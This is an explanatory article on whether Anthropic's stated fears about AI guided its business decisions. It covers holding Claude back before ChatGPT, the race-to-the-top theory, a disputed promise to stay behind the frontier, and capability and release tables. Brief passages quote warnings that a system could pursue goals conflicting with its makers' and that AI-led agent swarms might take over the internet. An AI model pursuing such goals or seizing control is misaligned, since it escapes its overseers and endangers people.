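# Anthropic's safety concerns and competitive pressure: what its conduct from 2022 to 2026 shows

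## What did Anthropic's founders fear, and what would show that the fear guides the company?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude family of models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in early 2021. Two of them, siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, are its chief executive and president. The founders said that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, but they set out to build it. By 2026, Anthropic was among the strongest developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best at the time. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Did the founders' fear influence what the company did, or would any company in its position have done the same?

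### The departure from OpenAI

Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research and Daniela Amodei its vice president of safety and policy, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million*. Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*, reported that Dario and six senior colleagues resigned in late 2020 and that seven more OpenAI staff soon followed.

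Amodei has explained the departure from OpenAI in several ways. In a July 2023 interview, reported in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said his group believed two things more firmly than most of their colleagues did. They believed that models keep improving as developers use more computing power to train them, and that computing power alone does not give a model its values, so safety needs separate work. In November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he denied that the group had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or over commercialisation. He said he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself and that the disagreement was about how to do such things.

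Dario Amodei's concerns were also personal. Someone who spoke with him at the time told Perrigo that he distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. According to a published summary, Amodei cited distrust and dishonesty in a June 2026 Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Daniela Amodei gives a more positive account, saying in a talk published by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were "running towards something".

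The founders' departure from OpenAI is decent evidence that they cared how AI gets built and whom they built it with. It is poor evidence that they would give up commercial success for safety, because by Amodei's account they never objected to selling AI. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) repeated a mild form of the popular story that safety people left because the company had gone commercial, but Amodei's account supports that story less than one might expect.

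### What they said they feared

In its first public statement, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised its first $124 million. The company wrote that May of "reliable" and "steerable" systems and expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term", but did not mention catastrophe.

In *Core views on AI safety*, published in March 2023, Anthropic wrote that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and that "we aren't confident it will go well". It gave two reasons. First, nobody knows how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and a system more competent than its makers could pursue goals that conflict with theirs. The post compares this to a chess novice trying to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Second, rapid progress could set off races in which companies or nations deploy systems they have no good reason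 to trust. Anthropic added that the systems of 2023 posed no imminent danger and that its whole picture might be wrong.

The same post described three scenarios, which differ in how hard it is to make AI safe. If it is easy, existing techniques will be nearly enough. If it is hard but possible, Anthropic's job is to find the techniques that work and spread them. If it is impossible, Anthropic's job is to prove that and raise the alarm so that the world stops AI development. The company promised to act as though the worst case might be true until it had sufficient evidence against it, which is a demanding promise for a business.

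That July, Amodei told Fortune that existential risks "are real" but "not happening today", and guessed that the chance of things going wrong was "maybe 10% or 20%". The same month, according to Perrigo, he told a Senate committee that systems able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025.

By 2026 Amodei's warnings had come to centre on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own, more capable successors. In full RSI, they do so without human involvement. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Lockwood excerpted, Amodei wrote that AI might be "only 1–2 years away" from building its next generation autonomously. That June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself*, "We are not there yet", but reported that it already delegated a growing share of AI development to AI. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve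 months AI might lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Anthropic filed its S-1, the prospectus that US law requires before a company lists its shares, in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted its warning to investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Some of that is legal habit, since companies going public routinely disclose a sprawling set of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter observed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Contrary to the headlines, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found existential risk mentioned only briefly, and thought that the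 company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

The founders have stated the fear for years, with growing urgency. Amodei dates his own work on AI's risks to 2016, before Anthropic existed, so he is unlikely to have invented the fear as marketing. That does not show how much the fear influences the company's decisions.

### Why build the thing one fears?

As Dubach summarised the founders' thesis in *Two Anthropics*, powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful companies take part, so careful companies should be at the front. If that is right, Anthropic would not reduce the danger by staying out, and there would be one fewer cautious developer. But the thesis leaves out timing, and a new competitor can make powerful AI arrive sooner by making its rivals hurry.

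In *Core views*, Anthropic argued that safety research needs large models because the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to watch how those methods change as models grow. It also argued that if large models are very dangerous, proving it will require work on large models. The company wrote that researchers who want to inspect a model's insides or retrain it need to develop such systems themselves rather than rent access to someone else's. It conceded that this creates "a difficult trade-off", since safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but "excessive caution" would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems.

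The software designer Andy Matuschak found this unpersuasive, and his objection still holds up. In *Anthropic*, he noted that the post never discusses incentives, though founders, funders and employees would all face enormous ones to accelerate. It also doesn't explain why other laboratories should pay attention to anything Anthropic did.

Anthropic answers the worry about incentives partly through its legal structure. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its mission (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). A trust with no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board. Anthropic's answer to the worry about other laboratories is the theory that Amodei calls the race to the top.

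### The race to the top

The familiar danger is a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety because its rivals might, and all end up worse off. Amodei compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each gain by betraying the other but both lose if both do it. He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the industry "so there is no prisoner's dilemma".

Amodei expects competitive pressure to spread responsible practices: a company adopts one, recruits or customers like it, and rivals copy it so as not to lose them. On this theory, it does not matter which company wins. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November 2026, Amodei (2026) described how he encourages the copying himself. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some practice X, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. "Almost without fail", he wrote,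 those companies become much more interested in X after a few such conversations. Two years earlier, he had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that once rivals have copied a practice, Anthropic loses its competitive advantage and has to find a new one, which keeps companies competing to act more responsibly.

Amodei says the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits to "a real tension", because the theory works better for the leading company, which can pull others up more forcefully, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic has handled this imperfectly and that its record supports the strategy overall.

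The admission matters because each strong model that makes Anthropic worth copying on safety also gives competitors something to beat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluded that Anthropic runs a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in order to run the race to the top, and that it induces others to join both. He also pointed to a footnote in which Amodei grants that the theory works from behind, though less powerfully, which raises the question of why Anthropic doesn't settle for second place. Amodei's answer would have to be that a leader's extra influence on rivals outweighs the extra speed it adds to the race, and he asserts this without measuring either. The influence is hard to measure. Rivals did publish safety policies that resemble Anthropic's, but Dubach pointed out that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure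 might have written them anyway.

### What competition demands

Staying at the frontier is expensive, most visibly in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a developer makes a new base model from enormous quantities of text. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, that frontier models that year would cost about $1 billion, and that the next generation might cost $10 billion. Anthropic started with $124 million. By the time of the S-1 it had raised $141 billion, on Mowshowitz's reading, and had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

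Those promises limit what the company can afford to postpone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported from the filing that, under one set of agreements, Anthropic will pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. That is more than half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reported from the filing's list of risks that the bills are largely fixed, while revenue rises and falls with use. Some of the suppliers also sell competing models.

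Customers can quickly leave Anthropic for a competitor whose model does their work better. In December 2025, Kahn described how Google and OpenAI had each overtaken Claude on some tests before Anthropic regained most of the top places with a new model in late November. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had by then switched to Claude for spreadsheets and slides because Claude did them better. Anthropic was releasing a model every three to four months. It also faced competition for staff. Meta was reportedly offering experienced researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, although Anthropic's mission helped it to keep people.

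The lead gained from all this is small. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei, in his November 2026 essay, described the US frontier laboratories as rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With leads that short, he could call a six-week delay "very substantial".

The sharpest conflict concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI). Amodei calls full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Yet Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that using AI to build better AI is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Keeping humans in the loop can reconcile the two statements, but commercial pressure pushes the company towards what Amodei says he fears most.

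### Four questions for each decision

The founders' sincerity would not show that their fear guides the company. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the journalist Reed Albergotti (2025) considered the charge that Anthropic's warnings are a commercial tactic and concluded that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". He also quoted the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff are worried but called the company's mission hypocritical. Both can be right, because people can believe their own warnings and still run their company much as a rival would.

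However, Amodei wrote that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. That claim can be checked, in part by asking four questions about each decision.

1. Did it cost something? The loss may be in money, lead or influence. Holding a model back from general release, which makes it available to all customers, costs less than it seems to if the company goes on using the model internally or sells it to selected partners.
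2. Would a purely commercial company have done otherwise? Ordinary firms also delay products that are faulty, short of capacity or likely to bring lawsuits. The telling cases are those where the harm would fall on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. A decision that passes both this question and the one about cost is a costly action: it loses the company something that a purely commercial rival would have kept.
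3. Can outsiders verify it? A contract that ended or a dated release leaves traces. A model that nobody outside has seen leaves almost none.
4. Did it last once the cost rose? Caution is cheap while no rival is close. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, warned Perrigo in 2024 that the laboratories' voluntary safety commitments "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive".

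Even with these questions, some evidence will mislead, mainly because a reputation for safety earns money. A Salesforce executive told Kahn that the company's customers in finance and health care pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Clark has said that Anthropic's "essential bet" is that "a safer technology makes more money". An apparent sacrifice may therefore be an investment that earns money later. Critics extend the point to politics. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that the rules Amodei wants would burden newcomers and protect incumbents, a charge he has flatly rejected. When he called for a slower pace in September 2026, some readers thought it was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, which does not endorse that view. The best protection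 is to compare the loss with the plausible gain in reputation, because a loss that is far larger is hard to dismiss as advertising.

Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic. It runs the tests, decides which results to publish, and estimates what it gave up by holding back. Anthropic says in its S-1 that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders mostly see the calls that ended in a release. Statements in the S-1 deserve somewhat more trust than essays, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus.

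The last difficulty is that someone who holds this fear can conclude that racing is right. If careless builders are close behind, and if Amodei is correct that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", then a frightened person would raise more money and train bigger models. A greedy person would do the same, so such decisions should not count as evidence for either side. The remaining evidence comes from occasions when fear and profit favored different choices, and there may not be many.

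An invented case shows how the questions work together. A laboratory finishes a model in March. Its testers find that the model gives real help to people who want to break into hospital networks, so managers delay general release for eight weeks while engineers build a filter. Two customers, worth $40 million a year, sign with a rival. Those customers can confirm the loss, but the test results are on the laboratory's own servers. Whether a commercial company would also have waited depends on who would have been harmed. It probably would have if the hospitals were its clients. In the fifth week, the rival releases an equally capable model with no filter. If the laboratory ships the next morning with its filter half built, it may be correct that delay no longer protects anyone, but it has stopped holding back as soon as doing so threatened to lose it more business. If the managers instead wait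 the remaining three weeks and lose a third customer, commercial motives explain their choice much less well, unless they use those weeks to promote the laboratory's caution to banks.

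## Did Anthropic hold back Claude before ChatGPT, and did that slow anyone down?

Anthropic had a working chatbot in 2022 before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but it did not release Claude until March 2023. Amodei says he waited because he was afraid of starting an arms race between AI companies. There is good evidence that Anthropic waited, but the evidence for the motive is mostly Amodei's word, and he gave his fullest accounts years later.

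### From the first Claude to the public one

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Tom Brown, a co-founder who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, remembers a version that people could talk to in Slack, the workplace messaging service, "maybe nine months" before ChatGPT, or around the start of March 2022. He said this in an interview with the start-up incubator Y Combinator, reproduced in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*. One of the interviewers also remembered Y Combinator using Claude in its own Slack, so at least one group of outsiders knew that Claude existed.

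In his TIME profile, Perrigo placed the decision in the summer, when Anthropic had roughly 50 people and had "just finished training" the model. The dates differ slightly, perhaps because Anthropic trained more than one version or because people don't remember the season exactly. Whichever date is right, Anthropic had Claude months before ChatGPT appeared.

Perrigo reported that Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing Claude and chose to keep testing it internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT "some three months later", on 30 November 2022, when Altman posted a link that let anyone sign up and use it for free, according to Fortune. That puts Amodei's decision around the end of August. Claude's public launch followed in March 2023, according to NDTV. That was between three and four months after ChatGPT's launch and about a year after Anthropic first trained Claude.

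### How the explanation changed

No memo or public statement from 2022 explaining the decision seems to have become public. The nearest thing is a paper from that year in which Anthropic's researchers warned that the industry's incentives would push companies to "deploy large generative models despite high uncertainty" about what the models could do. They therefore had this worry about the industry before ChatGPT, but the paper does not explain what they did with Claude.

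Anthropic gave the earliest account of the decision in *Core views* in March 2023. The company wrote that it had "decided to prioritize using [Claude] for safety research rather than public deployments", and that it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Its general reason was that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. For the same reason, it published little capabilities research and tried to be careful about demonstrations. It did not mention lost revenue or claim to have delayed a race.

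Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that Anthropic had held Claude back out of concern about a race. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he said, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

He was more definite by February 2026, when he said on the investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast that Anthropic had held Claude back because "we were worried that it would kick off an arms race" that would leave too little time to build the systems safely. When another company released its model, he decided that the race had begun and that Anthropic could release too, "but probably the world gained a few months". He called the choice "very commercially expensive". NDTV also quoted him as saying that the decision was "well documented", but most of the documentation consists of statements by Anthropic's own people. A contrast with OpenAI was likely to draw interest that month. He and Altman had just attracted attention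 by not joining hands in a group photograph at a summit in New Delhi, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

Over three years, Anthropic went from describing the decision as a choice about research priorities to describing it as a sacrifice that gave the world more time. The versions don't contradict each other, and Amodei may have felt freer to talk later. The 2023 version still deserves the most weight, because Anthropic wrote it within a year of the decision and claimed the least in it.

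Anthropic and Amodei both explain Claude's eventual release by what other companies had done, and neither mentions a safety test that Claude had to pass first. Anthropic did safety testing while it waited. If their explanations are accurate, it held Claude back out of concern about a race among AI companies and released it once that race had started.

### Could Anthropic have launched at all?

Brown's account is useful because it is less flattering than Amodei's. In an interview that Y Combinator published on 19 August 2025, according to Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), Brown said that the founders didn't know whether launching Claude would be good for the world, and that they hadn't thought very hard about how their company would do good. He also gave a more ordinary reason, saying that in hindsight they would not have had the "serving infrastructure" for a launch, meaning the chips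 and software that run a model for many users at once.

Brown said that the founders' doubts about launching came before the shortage of infrastructure, which could otherwise explain the whole episode without any fear of catastrophe. Because they weren't sure they wanted to launch, they "hesitated for too long" over building the infrastructure, and he regards that as a lesson for himself. The shortage was therefore partly a result of their hesitation. It would also have ruled out only a free service for millions of people. Anthropic could still have sold access to a few dozen companies or kept a waiting list. Once ChatGPT was out, Anthropic needed less than four months to release Claude.

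Claude's readiness alone does not seem to explain why Anthropic held it back. Anthropic was still testing Claude, and any company might hold back a product at that stage, but OpenAI released ChatGPT at a similar stage. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* recounts that some OpenAI employees were nervous about rushing out an unfinished product, and that Altman went ahead anyway.

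Uncertainty about demand is harder to dismiss. One speaker in the Y Combinator interview pointed out that ChatGPT had not launched yet, so nobody knew a chatbot would be a big deal. OpenAI seems not to have known either. Internally, ChatGPT was a "low-key research preview", and managers told staff not to present it as a product launch. Amodei told Kahn that when Anthropic started, "we didn't have any idea about how we would make money". Perrigo, by contrast, wrote that Amodei knew a release could bring fame and fortune.

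Amodei could have known that Claude might be a hit without expecting it to be one. That affects how much credit he deserves, because a promising experiment is easier to hold back than a certain hit. He believed he was giving up less than the fortune OpenAI went on to make.

Doubt about whether a launch would be good for the world was probably a real cause of Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. Brown had no obvious reason to invent that doubt, particularly as he presented the result as a mistake. The lack of preparation was probably also a cause, but Amodei's later accounts leave it out.

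### The prisoner's dilemma

Perrigo reported that Amodei compares his 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows that dilemma for Anthropic and OpenAI, each of which can release a chatbot or wait. The numbers are invented. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to Anthropic and the second is its value to OpenAI, counting both profit and safety.

| | OpenAI waits | OpenAI releases |
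|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Anthropic releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If OpenAI waits, Anthropic gets 3 by waiting too, but 4 by releasing, because it has the market to itself. If OpenAI releases, Anthropic gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing. Anthropic does better by releasing in both cases, and so does OpenAI. Both therefore release and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had waited.

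In this game, OpenAI does better by releasing whether or not Anthropic waits, so Anthropic loses 1 point by waiting alone and doesn't restrain OpenAI. To make waiting worthwhile, the payoffs have to change, for example through regulation or customers who reward caution, which is the aim of the race to the top.

His 2026 explanation fits a slightly different game. A release by Anthropic could "kick off" a race only if the other companies would otherwise have held back. Changing each 4 in the table to a 2 represents this by lowering the payoff from releasing alone. Each laboratory then prefers to wait if the other waits (3 against 2) and to release if the other releases (2 against 1). Game theorists call this an assurance game. If *p* is the probability that the rival will release, waiting is worth 3 − 2*p* on average and releasing is worth 2. A laboratory should therefore release if it thinks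 its rival is more likely than not to do so.

Anthropic's real situation was better than in either game, because it could still release Claude after OpenAI had launched. Waiting gave it a late start but did not shut it out for good. But the two games imply different effects on OpenAI. If the first table is right, OpenAI would have launched a chatbot whatever it had heard about Claude, whereas in the assurance game a rumour about Claude could have been enough to make it launch.

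### Did Claude hurry ChatGPT along?

In an online forum discussion of Anthropic's March 2023 post, one commenter claimed that news of Claude's abilities had leaked to OpenAI employees. The commenter's best guess, with about a 30% chance of being right, was that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT in substantial part because somebody had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude and been impressed. The commenter named no source.

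Some circumstantial evidence supports this. According to Briefly, Altman hoped "to beat a competitor to market". Briefly does not name the competitor, which could have been Anthropic or Google. Outsiders at Y Combinator were using Claude. Brown recalled that about 25 people from OpenAI had joined Anthropic within its first few months. Some of them presumably still had friends at OpenAI.

But OpenAI did not need Claude to learn that large language models were powerful. By Anthropic's account, its founding team had led the training of GPT-3 while at OpenAI, and OpenAI kept that model when they left. Amodei said on Kamath's podcast that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models". A rumour about Claude could plausibly have brought ChatGPT's launch forward by weeks or months, but it is much less likely to have given OpenAI the idea of a chatbot. The forum comment is not enough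 evidence to establish either.

Another participant in the discussion replied that OpenAI may have felt pressure from Anthropic, and that Anthropic may still have shown restraint by not racing to put out a demo or a product. The same person ranked a laboratory's options by how much they speed up AI development, from least to most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors find out about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it to customers. If the rumour is true, Anthropic ended up at the third option, which is still not harmless. It deserves credit for avoiding the last two, and OpenAI is responsible for its own launch.

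Amodei's claim that the world gained a few months is reasonable as an upper estimate if the alternative was a public launch of Claude at the end of August 2022, about three months before ChatGPT came out. That estimate assumes that Anthropic could have served the public by August, which Brown doubts, and that a chatbot from a little-known company of 50 people would have caused the same frenzy. If the alternative was never building Claude, keeping it private gained no time, and any rumour that reached OpenAI would have lost some. Anthropic's wait did not make OpenAI slow down in either case.

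### The four questions

The wait did hurt Anthropic commercially, but nobody has shown how much. Perrigo wrote that it "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars" and gave no calculation. Amodei said that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". In December 2025, Kahn put OpenAI at 800 million weekly users and Claude at tens of millions. The 2022 decision can't account for all of that gap, because OpenAI also had far more money and fame, and Anthropic was badly prepared to serve many users. Brown said that it was unclear whether Anthropic would succeed until Claude 3.5 proved good at coding, well over a year after the public release.

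Anthropic also did well in the market it was left with. According to figures the companies gave investors in 2025, Anthropic was earning $3.1 billion from selling developers and businesses direct access to its models, compared with OpenAI's $2.9 billion. Amodei told Kahn that he prefers business customers because consumer companies tend to depend on advertising, which gives them a reason to make their products addictive. The lasting loss from holding Claude back was therefore smaller than a comparison with ChatGPT suggests, though the decision wasn't a clever investment, since none of this was foreseeable in 2022.

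Holding Claude back also helped Anthropic's reputation somewhat. Perrigo reported that many people in the AI safety community saw the decision as a sign that the company put safety before money. A 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined costly signals, which are statements or actions that cost the sender something if it backs down. The report classed the Claude delay as an "installment cost", a signal that the sender pays for later. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

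The label doesn't fit very well, because Anthropic had made no public promise to wait that it could have broken. Most people learned of the delay only after it was over, so it was a weak signal in 2022. But this also makes the delay better evidence of sincerity, since a company that wanted to advertise its caution would have told people at the time.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that an ambitious, purely commercial company would have released Claude. But a participant in the forum discussion pointed out that Google's AI laboratories had not rushed out a chatbot either, and nobody attributes that to fears like those of Anthropic's founders. Large companies have reputations to protect and existing businesses that a new product could disrupt. Anthropic had neither, so its restraint is somewhat harder to explain commercially than Google's, though Anthropic held back partly because it was unprepared.

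People at Y Combinator used Claude before ChatGPT came out, so outsiders can verify that it existed by then. They can also verify the release dates, but not what Amodei was thinking in the summer of 2022. Emails or meeting notes from that summer would help a great deal, if Anthropic has them and publishes them.

Anthropic stopped holding Claude back once waiting meant losing a market to a rival. Before ChatGPT, nobody was sure that market existed. Afterwards it clearly did, and Anthropic released Claude within four months. By then, Amodei's reason for waiting, which was to avoid starting a race, no longer applied because the race had already begun. A company worried about an arms race would therefore have released Claude that spring, as would one worried about losing customers.

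## Did Anthropic stay behind the frontier afterwards?

Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, and for about a year its models stayed slightly behind the best on the market. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as better than GPT-4, and it has competed for first place ever since. Some early supporters accused the company of breaking a promise not to push AI forward. Nobody has produced a public promise of that kind, but several people had heard something close to one in private.

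### What Anthropic wrote and what people heard

Anthropic came closest to a written promise to stay behind the frontier in *Core views*, where it wrote that "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". That sentence explains why it published little capabilities research and doesn't cover releases. A reader could infer from the essay's account of the first Claude that Anthropic had a rule of letting others go first and then catching up, but Anthropic didn't write one down.

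Anthropic did say in the same essay that it planned to make a different commitment, to develop models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. Six months later it published the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). This kind of limit depends on Anthropic's own safeguards, so the company could respect it and still release the strongest model in the world.

Amodei seems to have gone further in conversation. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away believing the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". A critic later reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the crypto exchange FTX and another early investor, had the same impression. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who talked with Amodei in late October 2022, remembered a fairly detailed policy under which Anthropic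 would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research. As Gwern remembered it, the company would release only "second-best models" to the public, and would wait for someone else to raise the standard before catching up.

These are recollections, and the best-known ones became public only after Claude 3 had upset people. Gwern's is the most useful because it is specific and fits Anthropic's early releases, Claude 1 and Claude 2, which were both weaker than GPT-4. Some evidence also predates the dispute. Amodei said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2022 that Anthropic shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models much bigger than other organisations'. In 2023 a forum participant reported that an employee had recently told them Anthropic wanted to be near the front of the pack so that its research stayed relevant, "but not at the actual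 front".

Anthropic gave investors a different message. In a leaked pitch deck, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Gwern thought the two messages were compatible, since a laboratory can be far ahead in private and sell only its second-best model. That is possible, but it would be strange to ask investors for billions of dollars to fund such a plan.

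### The dispute over Claude 3

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 in three sizes, with Opus the largest. A press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Releases New Version of Claude That Beats GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra* said it set a new high for commercial conversational AI, "at least on paper". Anthropic argued in its launch post that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI's development, a position far from selling second-best models.

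It was less clear whether Opus advanced the frontier. Anthropic had compared it with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, but OpenAI had since released a better version, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on every benchmark for which forum users could find scores for both. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer model. Opus's most impressive result was on a set of graduate-level science questions, for which no GPT-4 Turbo score was available. One user who had argued that Opus was no substantial advance tried it for a day and conceded that it was moving the frontier "at least a little".

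The argument about the promise continued under a later forum post, *Anthropic AI made the right call*. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had talked regularly with its senior staff before he joined, wrote that he had heard of such a promise only once before Claude 3, from an outsider. He attributed the belief to "an honest miscommunication coupled to a game of telephone". He recalled staff saying that they wanted to think carefully about when to release, which he had always understood as strategy. Another participant replied that a different employee had confidently said the belief was widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined. Hubinger disputed this account of the employee's words.

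Some commenters thought it was naive to have believed the promise. One wrote that almost no commercial organisation of more than a few people could keep a commitment never to advance its field. A critic of Anthropic agreed that the promise was always likely to be broken, but pointed out that such restraint sounded more plausible when the company began, before ChatGPT and the money that followed.

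They also disagreed about whether Anthropic's advertising counted as evidence. One participant was inclined to discount it, since every company exaggerates its products. The critic answered that nobody can hold an organisation to its word if its public statements don't count. The critic has the better argument, because if Anthropic's policy was to avoid exciting its rivals, advertising that it had beaten them defeated the purpose, even if the model was only slightly better.

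The accounts make it likely that Anthropic had a working policy of not releasing the best model and that Amodei described it to people whose money and goodwill were useful to him. Some of them took it as more binding than he may have meant it. Similarly, employees later told a critic that staying back had been a strategic priority for a time but never an explicit commitment. There is still no proof that Anthropic made a binding promise. But even if nobody lied, critics can fairly complain that Anthropic benefited from the impression that it had made one and didn't announce that the policy had ended.

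### Claude's place on the capability index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led this index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. (Epoch apparently uses the date in the model's version name, 29 February, a few days before the launch.) So Anthropic advanced the public frontier, though not by much. Epoch put GPT-4 at about 126. If Opus was weaker than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as Anthropic's own results indicated, it scored below 130 and beat GPT-4 by less than about four points.

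The table compares Claude 3 Opus with leading models from other dates. It leaves out many that led briefly in between.

| Date | Model | Company | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | about 126 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | between 126 and 130 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130 |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | about 142 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150 |
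| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | about 154 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 167 |

OpenAI has the stronger record. It also had the two longest leads when The Decoder reported the figures, a year for GPT-4 and just over three months for o1, so no Claude model had led for longer than o1. By then the lead had changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Claude models could therefore have set several records between the dates in the table. Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous best score, from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, by about three points.

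Most of these records beat the previous best by a small margin. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, which is about two points every seven weeks (15 × 7 ÷ 52). The 90% confidence interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is roughly 155 to 161 (Tech Jack Solutions, 2026), about three times as wide as that gain. One company can therefore rank first on the index when two or three are effectively level.

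Other measures produce different leaders. DropThe, a technology site, recounts that Claude 3 Opus led Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous answers, until OpenAI retook the lead with GPT-4o two months later. Neuron Makers' *The crown changes hands monthly* (2026) counts five laboratories in two countries that claimed to have the world's best model between August 2025 and May 2026. Using its own index, however, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States.

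Anthropic now openly claims first place. When it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it published a score of 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a software test, against 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra (The Indian Express, *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*, 2026). Both figures come from Anthropic's own evaluations, but even if they overstate its lead, the company is plainly no longer trying to release the second-best model.

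### How often Anthropic releases models

The next table lists the main Claude models on general release, including Sonnet models that outperformed the larger Opus models of their day. It leaves out the small Haiku models, and also the Mythos models because Anthropic restricts them to selected organisations.

| Model | General release |
|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 14 March 2023 |
| Claude 2 | 11 July 2023 |
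| Claude 2.1 | 21 November 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 |
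| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 |
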